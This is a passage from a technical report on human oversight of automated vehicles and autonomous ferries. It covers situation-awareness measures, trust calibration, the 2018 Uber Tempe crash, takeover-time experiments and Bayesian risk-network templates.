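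Self-ratings are the easiest method to use. Operators rate how well they understood the situation after a session, but they cannot account for things they never noticed. An operator who missed a kayak that passed safely ten metres away has no reason to give a low rating, while one who saw it and spent an anxious minute deciding what to do may give a lower rating despite knowing more. Ratings also depend on memory and on how well the session turned out.

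A self-rating is therefore closer to a measure of confidence. It is still worth collecting because an analyst can compare it with a SAGAT score to identify operators who know little but feel confident. They are probably more dangerous than operators who know equally little but feel lost, because an operator who feels lost is more likely to look again or call for help.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) brought together 14 reviews covering more than 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. Most of the tools had limited evidence of validity. SAGAT had the most, but the reviews also raised concerns about how easy it is to use. A ferry company could reasonably use SAGAT to compare display designs in a simulator, and rely on gaze and other behaviour in the working control room.

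### Cause, link or label

Some researchers think situation awareness explains very little. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, take complacency, the insufficient checking of a machine that usually works, as their main example of a "folk model". They argue that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove these concepts wrong, and that people too easily apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They propose studying what people do instead of inferring their states of mind.

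Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness, workload and trust can all be measured and are supported by a large body of experiments. This is a good answer if researchers take the measurement before the failure, because they can then test whether a SAGAT score predicts it. They can't run that test on a label that an investigator applies after a collision. Awareness and performance can also differ, since an operator might answer every SAGAT question wrongly and still have a safe crossing if the ferry needs no help.

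But awareness predicts performance only weakly. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, though individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. By the calculation used for the hiring tests, about 58 per cent of people with above-average awareness would perform above average. Bakdash and colleagues conclude that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

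A higher awareness score is not enough evidence on its own for a new display. But the average may understate how much awareness matters when an operator has to take over from the machine. The machine does most of the routine work, so an operator's lack of awareness may have no consequences until something goes wrong.

The dispute affects where awareness belongs in a risk model. If awareness is a cause in its own right, the model needs a separate arrow from it to "missed takeover", and the analyst needs evidence that changing awareness alone changes the result. If it is a link, variables such as camera quality and workload affect the takeover through it. If it is only a label, the analyst should leave it out and model the camera, the workload and the operator's gaze directly.

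The second option has a useful mathematical consequence. Suppose the operator is aware of a misread kayak in 90 per cent of cases with a clear camera and 60 per cent with a poor one. Suppose also that an aware operator misses the takeover 2 per cent of the time and an unaware one 60 per cent of the time. The chance of a missed takeover is then

clear camera: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.078

poor camera: 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.252

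A model can leave out awareness, run an arrow straight from camera quality to missed takeover, and contain the same two probabilities. An analyst who has tested takeovers with both cameras therefore doesn't need awareness to predict them. Including awareness helps when the evidence is split, for example when one set of simulator sessions measured awareness with each camera and another measured takeovers by aware and unaware operators. The analyst should then leave out the direct arrow from the camera to avoid counting its effect twice, unless the camera also affects takeovers in some other way.

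Treating awareness as a link seems the best default for the ferry. *Performance Shaping Factors as Operator Performance Measures for Validation* (Mortenson and Boring, 2018) points out that control room tests commonly measure awareness as an outcome, and that designers can also change performance shaping factors to improve performance. It also warns that analysts, who cannot observe an operator's thinking directly, often cannot show how a measurable change, such as a slower reaction, leads to a particular error.

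Dekker later objected that investigators and courts had begun to accuse people of losing situation awareness, as though the phrase explained an accident. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker, argues that systems, rather than people, lose situation awareness. If the ferry's display never shows that the software has classified the kayak as driftwood, the operator cannot know this, however closely they watch the display. An analyst can represent this by adding an arrow from "classification shown on screen" to "awareness", which also gives the company something it can fix.

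### Trust and reliance

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) uses a standard definition of trust as an attitude, the belief that a machine will help achieve the operator's goals in an uncertain or vulnerable situation. Reliance is easily confused with trust, but it is behaviour, such as leaving the ferry in control or accepting its classification of a boat without checking.

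Operators' trust in a machine can differ from their reliance on it. An operator watching three ferries may rely on one they distrust because they have no time to check it. Another may trust a ferry completely but take over at a particular bend because the company requires it. In an experiment described by Lyons and colleagues, participants complied with a route planner twice as often when they saw its reasons for redirecting a drone, and an earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. Reliance is therefore a safer measure for predicting takeovers, and the control room can log it as checks, overrides and time spent looking elsewhere. A trust questionnaire may then help explain the pattern.

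How much operators should rely on a machine depends on the conditions, so neither more trust nor moderate trust is always best. Operators who distrust a good machine waste time checking it and sometimes take over when it is working well. Needless takeovers like these caused the collisions in the first section's example. Operators who rely on the machine too much miss its failures.

Suppose the ferry meets 900 boats in daylight and misclassifies one, and meets 100 in fog and misclassifies ten. An operator has time to check half of the 1,000 classifications, and a check always reveals an error. One operator checks half of the classifications in each condition and misses 5.5 errors on average. Another checks all 100 in fog and 400 of the 900 in daylight, and misses about 0.6 on average. A model that rated trust as low, medium or high would rate both operators as medium, because they accept the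 same share of classifications unchecked, but the first misses about ten times as many errors.

An operator with well-calibrated trust overrules the machine only when there is some sign that it is wrong. If the software classifies 95 per cent of boats correctly and the operator alone would classify 80 per cent correctly, overruling the software at random 5 per cent of the time matches its error rate but lowers the combined accuracy to about 94 per cent. Calibration therefore depends on recognising when the machine is likely to be wrong, and an analyst should measure it separately in each condition that matters, such as fog, darkness and crowded water.

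Operators also have to decide how much to rely on each machine in a fleet. Shaw had 161 students supervise four simulated drones that identified vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some participants, all four drones were always right, while for others, one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time. Participants could accept each identification immediately or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. In half of the conditions, they also received the drones' accuracy rates in advance and feedback after every response.

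Without this information, participants who had the unreliable drone trusted the three perfect drones less, gave all four similar trust ratings, and checked them about equally often. With the information, their ratings matched the drones' actual reliability more closely, but their performance did not improve. A company that judged its training by a trust questionnaire might therefore think the training had worked even though performance had not improved.

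Operators in this experiment were wrong to extend their distrust of one drone to the others, because the others were perfect. Doing so might be sensible in the ferry fleet, which shares software. An operator who sees one ferry misidentify a kayak has good reason to doubt the others near kayaks, unless the cause was specific to that ferry, such as a dirty lens. An analyst needs to know which failures the machines share before calling an operator's trust badly calibrated.

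### More automation and worse recoveries

Better automation can make the operator worse at taking over when it fails. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They divided the work into four stages, which were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a stage or took over later stages.

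The table shows rank correlations between the degree of automation and several results, calculated for each experiment and then averaged. A value of +1 means that each step up in automation went with a higher result, and −1 means that each step up went with a lower one.

| Result | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance of the person and machine together | 16 | +0.51 |
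| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine performance and worsen recovery from a breakdown. The trade-off was sharpest when a system went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that included this change, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions when poor recovery would have serious consequences.

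The figure of −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a complete breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey had helped to run both. The figure for situation awareness, −0.29, comes partly from experiments that tested awareness directly, but Onnasch and colleagues also counted certain errors, such as following wrong advice from the machine, as signs of lost awareness. To the extent that the figure reflects those errors, it cannot also explain them. Dekker and Hollnagel made a similar complaint.

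All but four of the experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Their caution seems right about the size of the effect, but its direction is more credible because the airline pilots who rarely navigated without a computer also struggled when they had to do so.

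A machine's reliability matters as well as its degree of automation. In the first section's example, missed takeovers caused 5 collisions per 100,000 crossings. Suppose a software update makes takeovers necessary only a tenth as often, but operators come to rely on the software so heavily that they miss half of the takeovers instead of one in 20. The collision rate would not change. These figures are invented and the drop in performance is severe, but an analyst who kept the one-in-20 miss rate after the update would wrongly report a tenfold improvement.

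Research on cars does not yet support a single figure for the effect of partial automation on drivers' workload and attention. Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because experiments had produced mixed results. Some found that automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of workload, while others found levels similar to manual driving. Some also found that drivers glanced away from the road much more often. An analyst should therefore measure reliance on the particular system being modelled, with operators who have used it long enough to form habits.

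### The 2018 Tempe crash

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, shows how overreliance can combine with poor supervision. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash almost second by second. Uber was testing an automated Volvo with one operator in the driver's seat. At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car was travelling at roughly 45 miles per hour when Herzberg pushed a bicycle across the road ahead of it, where there was no crosswalk.

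The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software alternately classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous positions each time the classification changed. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk unless it consistently classified them as pedestrians. It therefore failed to predict her path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid braking for false alarms, and the car gave no alert until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

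The operator had looked down about six seconds before impact, towards where she had put her phone, and looked up about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

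About 19 minutes earlier, the system had alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond to an alert, and in practice she was acting as an operator on standby. The car's design, however, depended on a backup operator, who also had to catch failures that came without an alert.

The operator spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down, but this percentage alone is a poor measure of the danger because it leaves out how long each glance lasted. If a driver has three seconds to notice a hazard, one-second glances that add up to 34 per cent of the trip never make her look up too late, while six-second glances with the same total make her miss about 17 per cent of hazards that appear at random moments. In the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.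 Her longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. But the video doesn't prove that the car's reliability led her to watch television, since she might have done the same in any dull job. A risk model can be built without settling this, because long glances away from the road are dangerous whatever the reason.

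The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, calls it surprising that the NTSB separated these from the probable cause, since it accepted that people are very bad at monitoring automation. The objection has some force, because if most people would eventually stop watching, a company that relies on them to watch has created much of the risk. But the operator was still breaking a clear rule against using a phone, so a risk model needs variables for both the operator and the company.

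An analyst who rated only the usual variables of training, experience and fatigue would have judged the operator fit for the job. She had completed a training programme of at least three weeks and had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. She had been in the job for nine months, long enough that SPAR-H would no longer count her as inexperienced. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue and ruled out experience and knowledge of the system as factors. The table lists variables that a model would have needed, and where Uber could have found the information before the crash.

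| Variable | What the NTSB found | Information available beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Long glances away from the road | Repeated glances of several seconds | Video from the camera facing the operator |
| Checks by supervisors | Rare, and no evidence of any for this operator | A log of which shifts supervisors reviewed |
| A second person in the car | Uber moved to a single operator about five months earlier | Staffing records |
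| Warning time | The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact | The braking design and simulated emergencies |
| Independent emergency braking | Uber had switched off Volvo's system during automated driving | The car's configuration |
| Hazards outside the software's abilities | The software could not anticipate people crossing away from a crosswalk | Operators' experience, since they routinely met such pedestrians |

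Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Nobody could calculate a rate of phone use from these cases, because Uber had no record of how many videos its supervisors checked, and they usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation. If supervisors had instead watched 60 randomly chosen shifts and found no phone use, they could have been 95 per cent confident that it occurred in fewer than 5 per cent of shifts.

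The missing safeguards also made the operator's attention more important. Uber removed the second person after a tablet made it simpler to record unusual events, but that person had also watched the road and, by being there, reminded the operator to watch it. Uber switched off Volvo's braking system because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Together, these decisions left a lone operator, whom nobody was checking, as almost the only protection against a failure that the car gave no warning of. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's system on, and installed a camera that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several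 seconds.

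## Time to take over control: an experiment with an autonomous ferry

In the Tempe crash, the car's alert came too late for anyone to respond. A takeover can succeed only if the time the person needs is no longer than the time available, so a risk model has to represent both.

### The takeover sequence

To take over, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. Suppose a boat will hit the ferry in 20 seconds. The operator takes 6 seconds to notice it, 5 to work out that the ferry will not avoid it, 3 to decide to reverse and 1 to switch to manual control. That leaves 5 seconds for the manoeuvre. If the ferry needs 8 seconds to get clear, the boat will hit it even though the operator took control before the collision.

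Researchers who study cars use the same arithmetic. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on the subject. They define takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. The time budget is how long the car gives the driver before it reaches its limits. The difference between them is the takeover buffer:

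takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

In the ferry example, the buffer is 20 − 15 = 5 seconds. A model that records only whether the operator took control before the collision would count this case as a success, so timeliness and quality need separate variables.

### Two boats on a canal

In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) measured both in a simulator, using a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, a small passenger ferry that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology built to cross a canal in Trondheim. The 32 participants supervised the simulated ferry from a control room, with a joystick for steering and a panel for switching between automatic and manual control.

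In each test, the ferry crossed back and forth by itself until a boat came within 40 metres. It then stopped to let the boat pass, which left it in the path of another boat. The software could not handle two boats at once, so the participant had to take control to prevent a collision. Cheng and colleagues varied five factors, each with two levels.

| Factor | One level | The other level |
|---|---|---|
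| Experience | 16 licensed navigators | 16 regular players of video games |
| Boredom | 5 minutes of watching before the hazard | 30 minutes |
| Task complexity | One ferry, fewer than ten other boats | Three ferries, fifteen other boats |
| Time available | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Warning | On | Off |

The researchers counted a takeover as timely if it came before the collision. Its quality was adequate if, at that moment, both boats were farther from the ferry than the combined length of the ferry and one boat (about 15 metres). They also measured how close the boats came afterwards, and asked participants in interviews whether they had noticed the danger in advance and had a strategy for avoiding it.

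To build a Bayesian network from the results, they tested each factor against each measure and drew an arrow wherever the p-value was below 0.05. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the factor had no effect. For takeover time, the p-values were below 0.0001 for time available, 0.0072 for the warning, 0.0353 for task complexity, 0.1561 for boredom and 0.9937 for experience, so only the first three factors have arrows to takeover time. The table shows the share of takeovers that were timely in each combination.

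| Task | 20 seconds, warning on | 20 seconds, warning off | 60 seconds, warning on or off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ferry, light traffic | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, heavier traffic | 75% | 0% | 100% |

With 60 seconds, every participant took over before the collision. With 20 seconds, three ferries and no warning, nobody did.

A takeover that was both timely and of adequate quality was much rarer. In the network, its probability is about 0.69 with 60 seconds and 0.20 with 20 seconds. With 20 seconds, 62.5 per cent of takeovers were timely on average, and about 31 per cent of those are treated as adequate in the network, which gives the figure of about 0.20. If Cheng and colleagues had recorded only timeliness, the ferry would have looked about three times as safe with 20 seconds as it does when quality is also counted. Even an adequate takeover did not guarantee a good manoeuvre,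 and three sessions ended in a collision after the participant had taken control.

### How much the time available explains

The result for quality partly follows from how Cheng and colleagues measured it. The approaching boat travelled at about 5 knots, or 2.6 metres per second, so it started roughly 51 metres away in the 20-second sessions and 154 metres away in the 60-second ones. If an operator takes control after 15 seconds in both, the boat is 13 metres from the ferry in the short session, which counts as inadequate, and 116 metres away in the long one. The operator may have understood the situation equally well both times, so distance is a poor measure of their judgement. It still matters for safety, because a closer boat is harder to avoid.

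Time available also ranks first partly because the two levels are so far apart. Judging by the table, time would have made no difference to timeliness if the experiment had compared 60 seconds with 120, and the effect would probably have been too small to detect if it had compared 20 with 22. The result supports the claim that 20 seconds is often too short for this task, but not that time matters more than warnings or workload in general.

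Sixty seconds is also generous for this ferry. The real crossing is about 85 metres long and takes about a minute, according to *Human Reliability Analysis of a safety operator on an autonomous passenger ferry* (Gargadennec, 2023). A hazard that develops halfway across would leave much less than 60 seconds before the ferry docks, so the 20-second results may be closer to ordinary operation.

The effect of task complexity is harder to interpret because participants with three ferries also had more boats to watch, and either or both could have slowed them down. More vehicles may not always be worse. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, people who supervised automated road vehicles had the best situation awareness with five vehicles. With only three, they tended to micromanage and take over unnecessarily.

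Cheng and colleagues could not have found needless takeovers, because every session contained a real hazard. To estimate the rate of such takeovers, they would have needed sessions in which the right response was to do nothing.

### Percentages from a handful of sessions

All the percentages in the table of timely takeovers are multiples of 25, which suggests four sessions in each combination. The zero would then mean none out of four, and the true chance of a timely takeover could plausibly be as high as 50 per cent. Timely takeovers fell by 25 percentage points when either there was no warning or there were three ferries, and by 100 when both applied. This apparently strong interaction could be due to chance. If the two losses simply added up, half of the takeovers would be late on average, and all four would still be late in one out of 16 experiments.

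The results with 60 seconds of warning have the same weakness. All 16 takeovers were timely, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17 per cent, but the network sets the rate at zero. When Cheng and colleagues entered a failed takeover and a failed manoeuvre as evidence, the network gave a probability of 1 that the operator had only 20 seconds. An accident investigator who relied on the network would rule out a longer warning time because of 16 simulator sessions.

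A crude remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every combination. Zero successes out of four then becomes one out of six (17 per cent), and four out of four becomes five out of six (83 per cent). These figures are no more accurate as measurements, but they allow later evidence to change the answer.

The counts also do not agree. Four sessions per combination would mean six collisions before a takeover, but Cheng and colleagues excluded ten sessions from the later analysis because of such collisions. Either the number of sessions varied between combinations or there is an error. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the small dataset makes the probabilities uncertain. The table is better used to plan a larger experiment than to supply a human error probability for a safety case.

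### Boredom and the quality of the takeover

In the network, boredom (here the length of the wait) affects the quality of the takeover, the operator's strategy and the manoeuvre afterwards, but not the takeover time. This is plausible because an operator whose mind has wandered can still press a button when a warning appears, but may not know where the other boats are or which way to steer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a long period of automation reduces operators' perception and situation awareness, and recommend giving them activities that keep them alert.

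However, their figures for the manoeuvre do not show that waiting longer did harm. If anything, the people who had waited longer did better. They rated the situation as good when the ferry stayed at a safe distance from both boats after the takeover. With 20 seconds available, the situation was good in none of the sessions after a 5-minute wait and in half of those after a 30-minute wait. With 60 seconds, it was good in 25 and 33 per cent of sessions, respectively.

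These figures exclude participants whose ferry collided before they took over. Those who remained in the 20-second group may have been the most alert, and the number excluded may differ from one wait to another. The arrow from boredom to the manoeuvre justifies further study, but an analyst should not assume that it represents a harmful effect.

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) report wider results from the same laboratory in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. They also found that the longer wait made only a minor difference to participants' performance, although it affected their boredom. Thirty minutes is much shorter than a working shift, so neither paper rules out a larger effect on an operator who has watched uneventful crossings for months.

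### Why experience disappeared from the model

Experience had no significant effect on any measure, so Cheng and colleagues left it out of the network. This assumes its effect is exactly zero, which is a much stronger claim than the data support.

Suppose takeover times vary between people with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. With 16 people in each group, an observed difference close to zero is compatible with a true difference of about 7 seconds in either direction, which is more than a third of the time available in the shorter sessions. The p-value of 0.9937 means the two groups' averages were almost identical in this sample, not that there is a 99 per cent chance that experience is irrelevant.

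Sample size therefore affected which variables entered the model. With the same standard deviation, an observed difference of 4 seconds would have a p-value of about 0.27 with 32 participants and 0.0004 with 320. Under the 0.05 rule, only the larger experiment would lead to a model that includes experience, although the difference between the groups was the same. The rule can also let in variables that don't matter. Five factors and five measures make 25 tests, so about one would pass by chance even if none of the factors had any effect. Ten passed, and most of those effects are probably real, but an analyst cannot tell which might be due to chance.

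The p-value is also a poor guide to the size of an effect. Averaged over the other factors, 31 per cent of takeovers were late with three ferries and 6 per cent with one. Likewise, 31 per cent were late without a warning and 6 per cent with one, although the p-value for complexity was five times that for the warning.

The comparison between gamers and navigators also does not test training on the system, because neither group had worked as operators of this ferry. Navigators know how boats behave and gamers are used to screens and joysticks, so their advantages may have cancelled out. Veitch and colleagues likewise found that both groups had useful skills and neither excelled. They agree with Cheng and colleagues that three vessels and a short time window made performance worse, and found that the absence of decision support did too. This agreement is not a replication, because the results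 come from the same experiment.

To test the effect of training, researchers would have to train half of a group of similar people to handle two boats at once, then compare the halves on a hazard neither had rehearsed. Gargadennec analysed the same ferry with SPAR-H and found that the probability of failing a manual takeover at least doubled when the operator moved from the ferry to a control room. Gargadennec also recommended more training for operators who might have to steer the ferry. SPAR-H has a multiplier for training, but the network of Cheng and colleagues has no input for it, although training ranks first in some other marine models.

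### What driving experiments add

There is much more research on takeovers in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time in an experimental condition ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. The table shows how much the average changed when experiments varied one condition at a time.

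| Change | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| A request with sound or vibration instead of only a visual one | 1.41 seconds faster |
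| A second takeover instead of a first | 1.00 second faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer experiments. Age had no clear effect, perhaps because older drivers make up for slower reactions by responding more cautiously.

The effect of practice is important for the ferry. A single earlier takeover in the same experiment made drivers a second faster, a large improvement on an average of less than three seconds. Gold, Happee and Bengler (2018), in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, also found a strong effect of repetition. They fitted their models to 753 takeovers and checked them on another 729, mostly from other researchers' experiments. Time budget and traffic density also had strong effects, while age and side tasks explained little. Experience with takeovers therefore seems to matter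 in cars, although a background in navigation or gaming made no detectable difference on the ferry. But some of the benefit may come from expecting another request, and that expectation would fade during months of uneventful work.

Drivers also take longer to take over when they have more time, because they check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. If the ferry's operators average 25 seconds when they have 60, we therefore cannot conclude that most of them would fail with 20, because some would hurry. A faster response is also not necessarily safer. In *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering and a moderate increase in crashes. Urgent situations probably explain much of this, since they cause both hurried responses and crashes.

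The newer meta-analysis associates heavier traffic with faster takeovers and urgent requests with slower ones, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for both in theirs. The results may differ because the two meta-analyses used different definitions and mixes of experiments. An analyst should not give traffic a fixed effect on takeover time, but its effect on takeover quality is more consistent.

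In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) had 57 people each take over a simulated car nine times at 100 kilometres per hour, always with 7 seconds' notice. In denser traffic, drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. They also felt less satisfied and less safe. A memory task beforehand also brought them closer to a collision, but did not make them feel they had less time. If ferry operators are similar, asking them whether they had enough time would miss some of the danger.

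In the same experiment, safety and comfort were best with a buffer of about 5 to 6 seconds, and the researchers propose adding a buffer to each driver's predicted takeover time. But every driver got the same 7 seconds' notice, so a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds means that the driver responded within 1 to 2 seconds. Those drivers may have done well because they were more alert or more skilled. To find out what a longer buffer does, researchers would have to vary the notice.

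Averages can also hide the slow responses that cause accidents. Takeover times usually have a long tail, and the lognormal distribution is a common way to represent it. If takeover times are lognormal with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, about 2 per cent of drivers need more than 7 seconds. Under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, 0.4 per cent would. Zhang and colleagues add that the reported averages exclude drivers who never respond, which makes the averages look better than they should. For a risk model, the share of responses that come too late is more useful than the mean.

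### From cars to ships

Takeover times measured in cars do not transfer to ships, and may not even transfer from simulators to real cars. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, less than half the average in the meta-analysis of mostly simulated driving. The real cars probably had test drivers whose job was to watch the road. A remote operator, however, may be watching another ferry and has to understand the scene through cameras.

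On large ships, takeover times are measured in minutes. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela et al., 2025) reports a survey of 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer, which resembles a request from an autonomous ship. The captains estimated that in an emergency they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation, though some needed up to 10 minutes. In the most stressful cases they recalled, they had an average of 8.1 minutes before it was too late.

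Captains' estimates had almost no correlation with their years of experience (−0.007). But the estimates come from memory, and the times include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a desk would not have to make. The survey is more informative about what captains found helpful. In the 37 most stressful cases, they rated the officer's handover effective in 27 and the bridge alarms in only 18. Unlike a simple alarm, an officer can explain what has happened and answer questions. This fits the distinction between noticing and understanding, because a louder alarm speeds up only the noticing.

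On a ferry, as in a car, the analyst can compare the time the operator needs to take over with the time available, and can expect a clear warning and practice on the system to help. But the size of each effect has to be measured with the ferry's own operators, screens and delays. Until such data exist, driving studies are a reasonable guide to which variables to test first.

Ships can also slow down or hold position while the operator catches up, which a car on a motorway often cannot do. *Foundation models on the bridge* recommends using safe fallback actions to give the operator more time to intervene after an alert. This could help more than training operators to respond a few seconds faster. But in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, stopping for one boat put the ferry in the path of the other. Before counting a stop as extra time for the operator, an analyst has to check that the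 stopping place will stay safe for that long.

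## Joining the variables in one model: a worked Bayesian network

Cheng and colleagues could draw arrows only from the five factors they varied in their simulator. A network based on published research can include many more human variables, but its probabilities rest largely on judgement. In *A risk model for autonomous marine systems and operation*, Thieme and Utne built such a network for autonomous underwater vehicles, which can adapt their programmed routes to some extent. Radio signals travel poorly underwater, so the operators cannot steer the vehicle as they would a ferry. They program it, follow its status messages, and change or abort the mission if something goes wrong.

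The network has 24 variables. The final one, human autonomy collaboration, is the joint performance of the operators and the vehicle, which Thieme and Utne rate as adequate or inadequate. Inadequate collaboration makes a failed mission or a lost vehicle more likely, but is not itself an accident.

### The operators' side of the network

The final variable depends directly on operator performance, vehicle performance and the level of autonomy, which ranges from 1 (manual control) to 10 (full autonomy). Vehicle performance depends on the reliability of the vehicle's functions and on its situation awareness. The part of the network for operator performance is more elaborate. Thieme and Utne rated each link as strong or weak.

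| Variable | Strong influences | Weak influences |
|---|---|---|
| Operator performance | Training, experience, operators' situation awareness | Fatigue, procedures, reaction time |
| Operators' situation awareness | Training, trust, workload, feedback from the vehicle | Communication between operators, delay on the link |
| Trust | Experience, feedback, reliability of the vehicle | Training |
| Reaction time | Experience, workload, delay on the link | Training |
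| Fatigue | Workload, shift pattern | Mission duration |
| Workload | Number of simultaneous tasks, vehicles per operator | Level of autonomy |

Training improves operator performance both directly and through awareness, reaction time and trust. Trust and workload have no direct link to performance in the paper's ratings, although its text names both as influences. In the ratings, trust acts through awareness, while workload acts through awareness, reaction time and fatigue.

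Fatigue is linked only to operator performance, and the link is weak. Thieme and Utne reason that a tired operator can still perform adequately, and that researchers have not studied fatigue much in this kind of work. But without arrows from fatigue to reaction time or awareness, a tired operator in the network reacts as quickly and notices as much as a rested one, contrary to what sleep researchers find. The link from reaction time is also weak, because underwater vehicles are slow and operators usually have plenty of time. An analyst would need to strengthen both links for a ferry whose operator may have 20 seconds to respond.

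### Filling the tables with templates

Operator performance has six influences with three states each, so its conditional probability table has 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Nobody has the data to fill them in one by one. Thieme and Utne instead used one template for strong links and another for weak ones, a shortcut they adapted from a risk model of maintenance on offshore petroleum installations. Each cell below gives the probabilities that the affected variable is in its worst, intermediate and best state.

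| State of the influence | Strong link | Weak link |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Intermediate | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 |
| Best | 0.01, 0.09, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |

A strong link has a weight of 3 and a weak link has a weight of 1. The weights for operator performance add up to 12, so training contributes 3/12 of the result and fatigue contributes 1/12. For each combination of states, the analyst looks up the template for each influence, multiplies it by that influence's share, and adds the results.

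Vehicle performance is the simplest case because it has only two influences, both strong, and each supplies half. Suppose the vehicle's functions have mediocre reliability (between 95 and 99 per cent) and its situation awareness is low. Mediocre reliability gives a 0.05 chance of low performance and low awareness gives 0.90, so the table entry for low performance is

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.025 + 0.45 = 0.475

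The paper's explanation attaches these two contributions to the wrong labels, but the total is correct.

Averaging this way is the same as picking one influence at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copying its state with occasional errors. The results are odd when the influences disagree. The model gives a vehicle with unreliable functions and excellent awareness a 45.5 per cent chance of low performance, a 45.5 per cent chance of high performance, and a 9 per cent chance of anything in between. An engineer would probably expect low performance, since awareness is of little use to a vehicle that cannot act on it.

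Averaging also rules out interactions. Raising reliability from low to high cuts the chance of low vehicle performance by 0.445, whatever the vehicle's awareness. Thieme and Utne chose a Bayesian network partly because human factors do not interact linearly, but their templates combine them linearly. The network could not represent an operator whose tiredness is dangerous only when the alarm is poor.

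### Two bad states of trust

Most of the variables run from worst to best, but trust runs from distrust to overreliance, and both ends are bad. Thieme and Utne use the "worst" row of the strong template for both, so trust's share of the calculation gives a 0.90 chance of low situation awareness in either state. They also had to decide which state each influence leads to.

| Influence on trust | Distrust | Adequate trust | Overreliance |
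|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the vehicle | Low | Mediocre | High |
| Feedback from the vehicle | Poor | Good | Mediocre |
| Operators' experience | Low | High | Medium |
| Operators' training | Low | High | Adequate |

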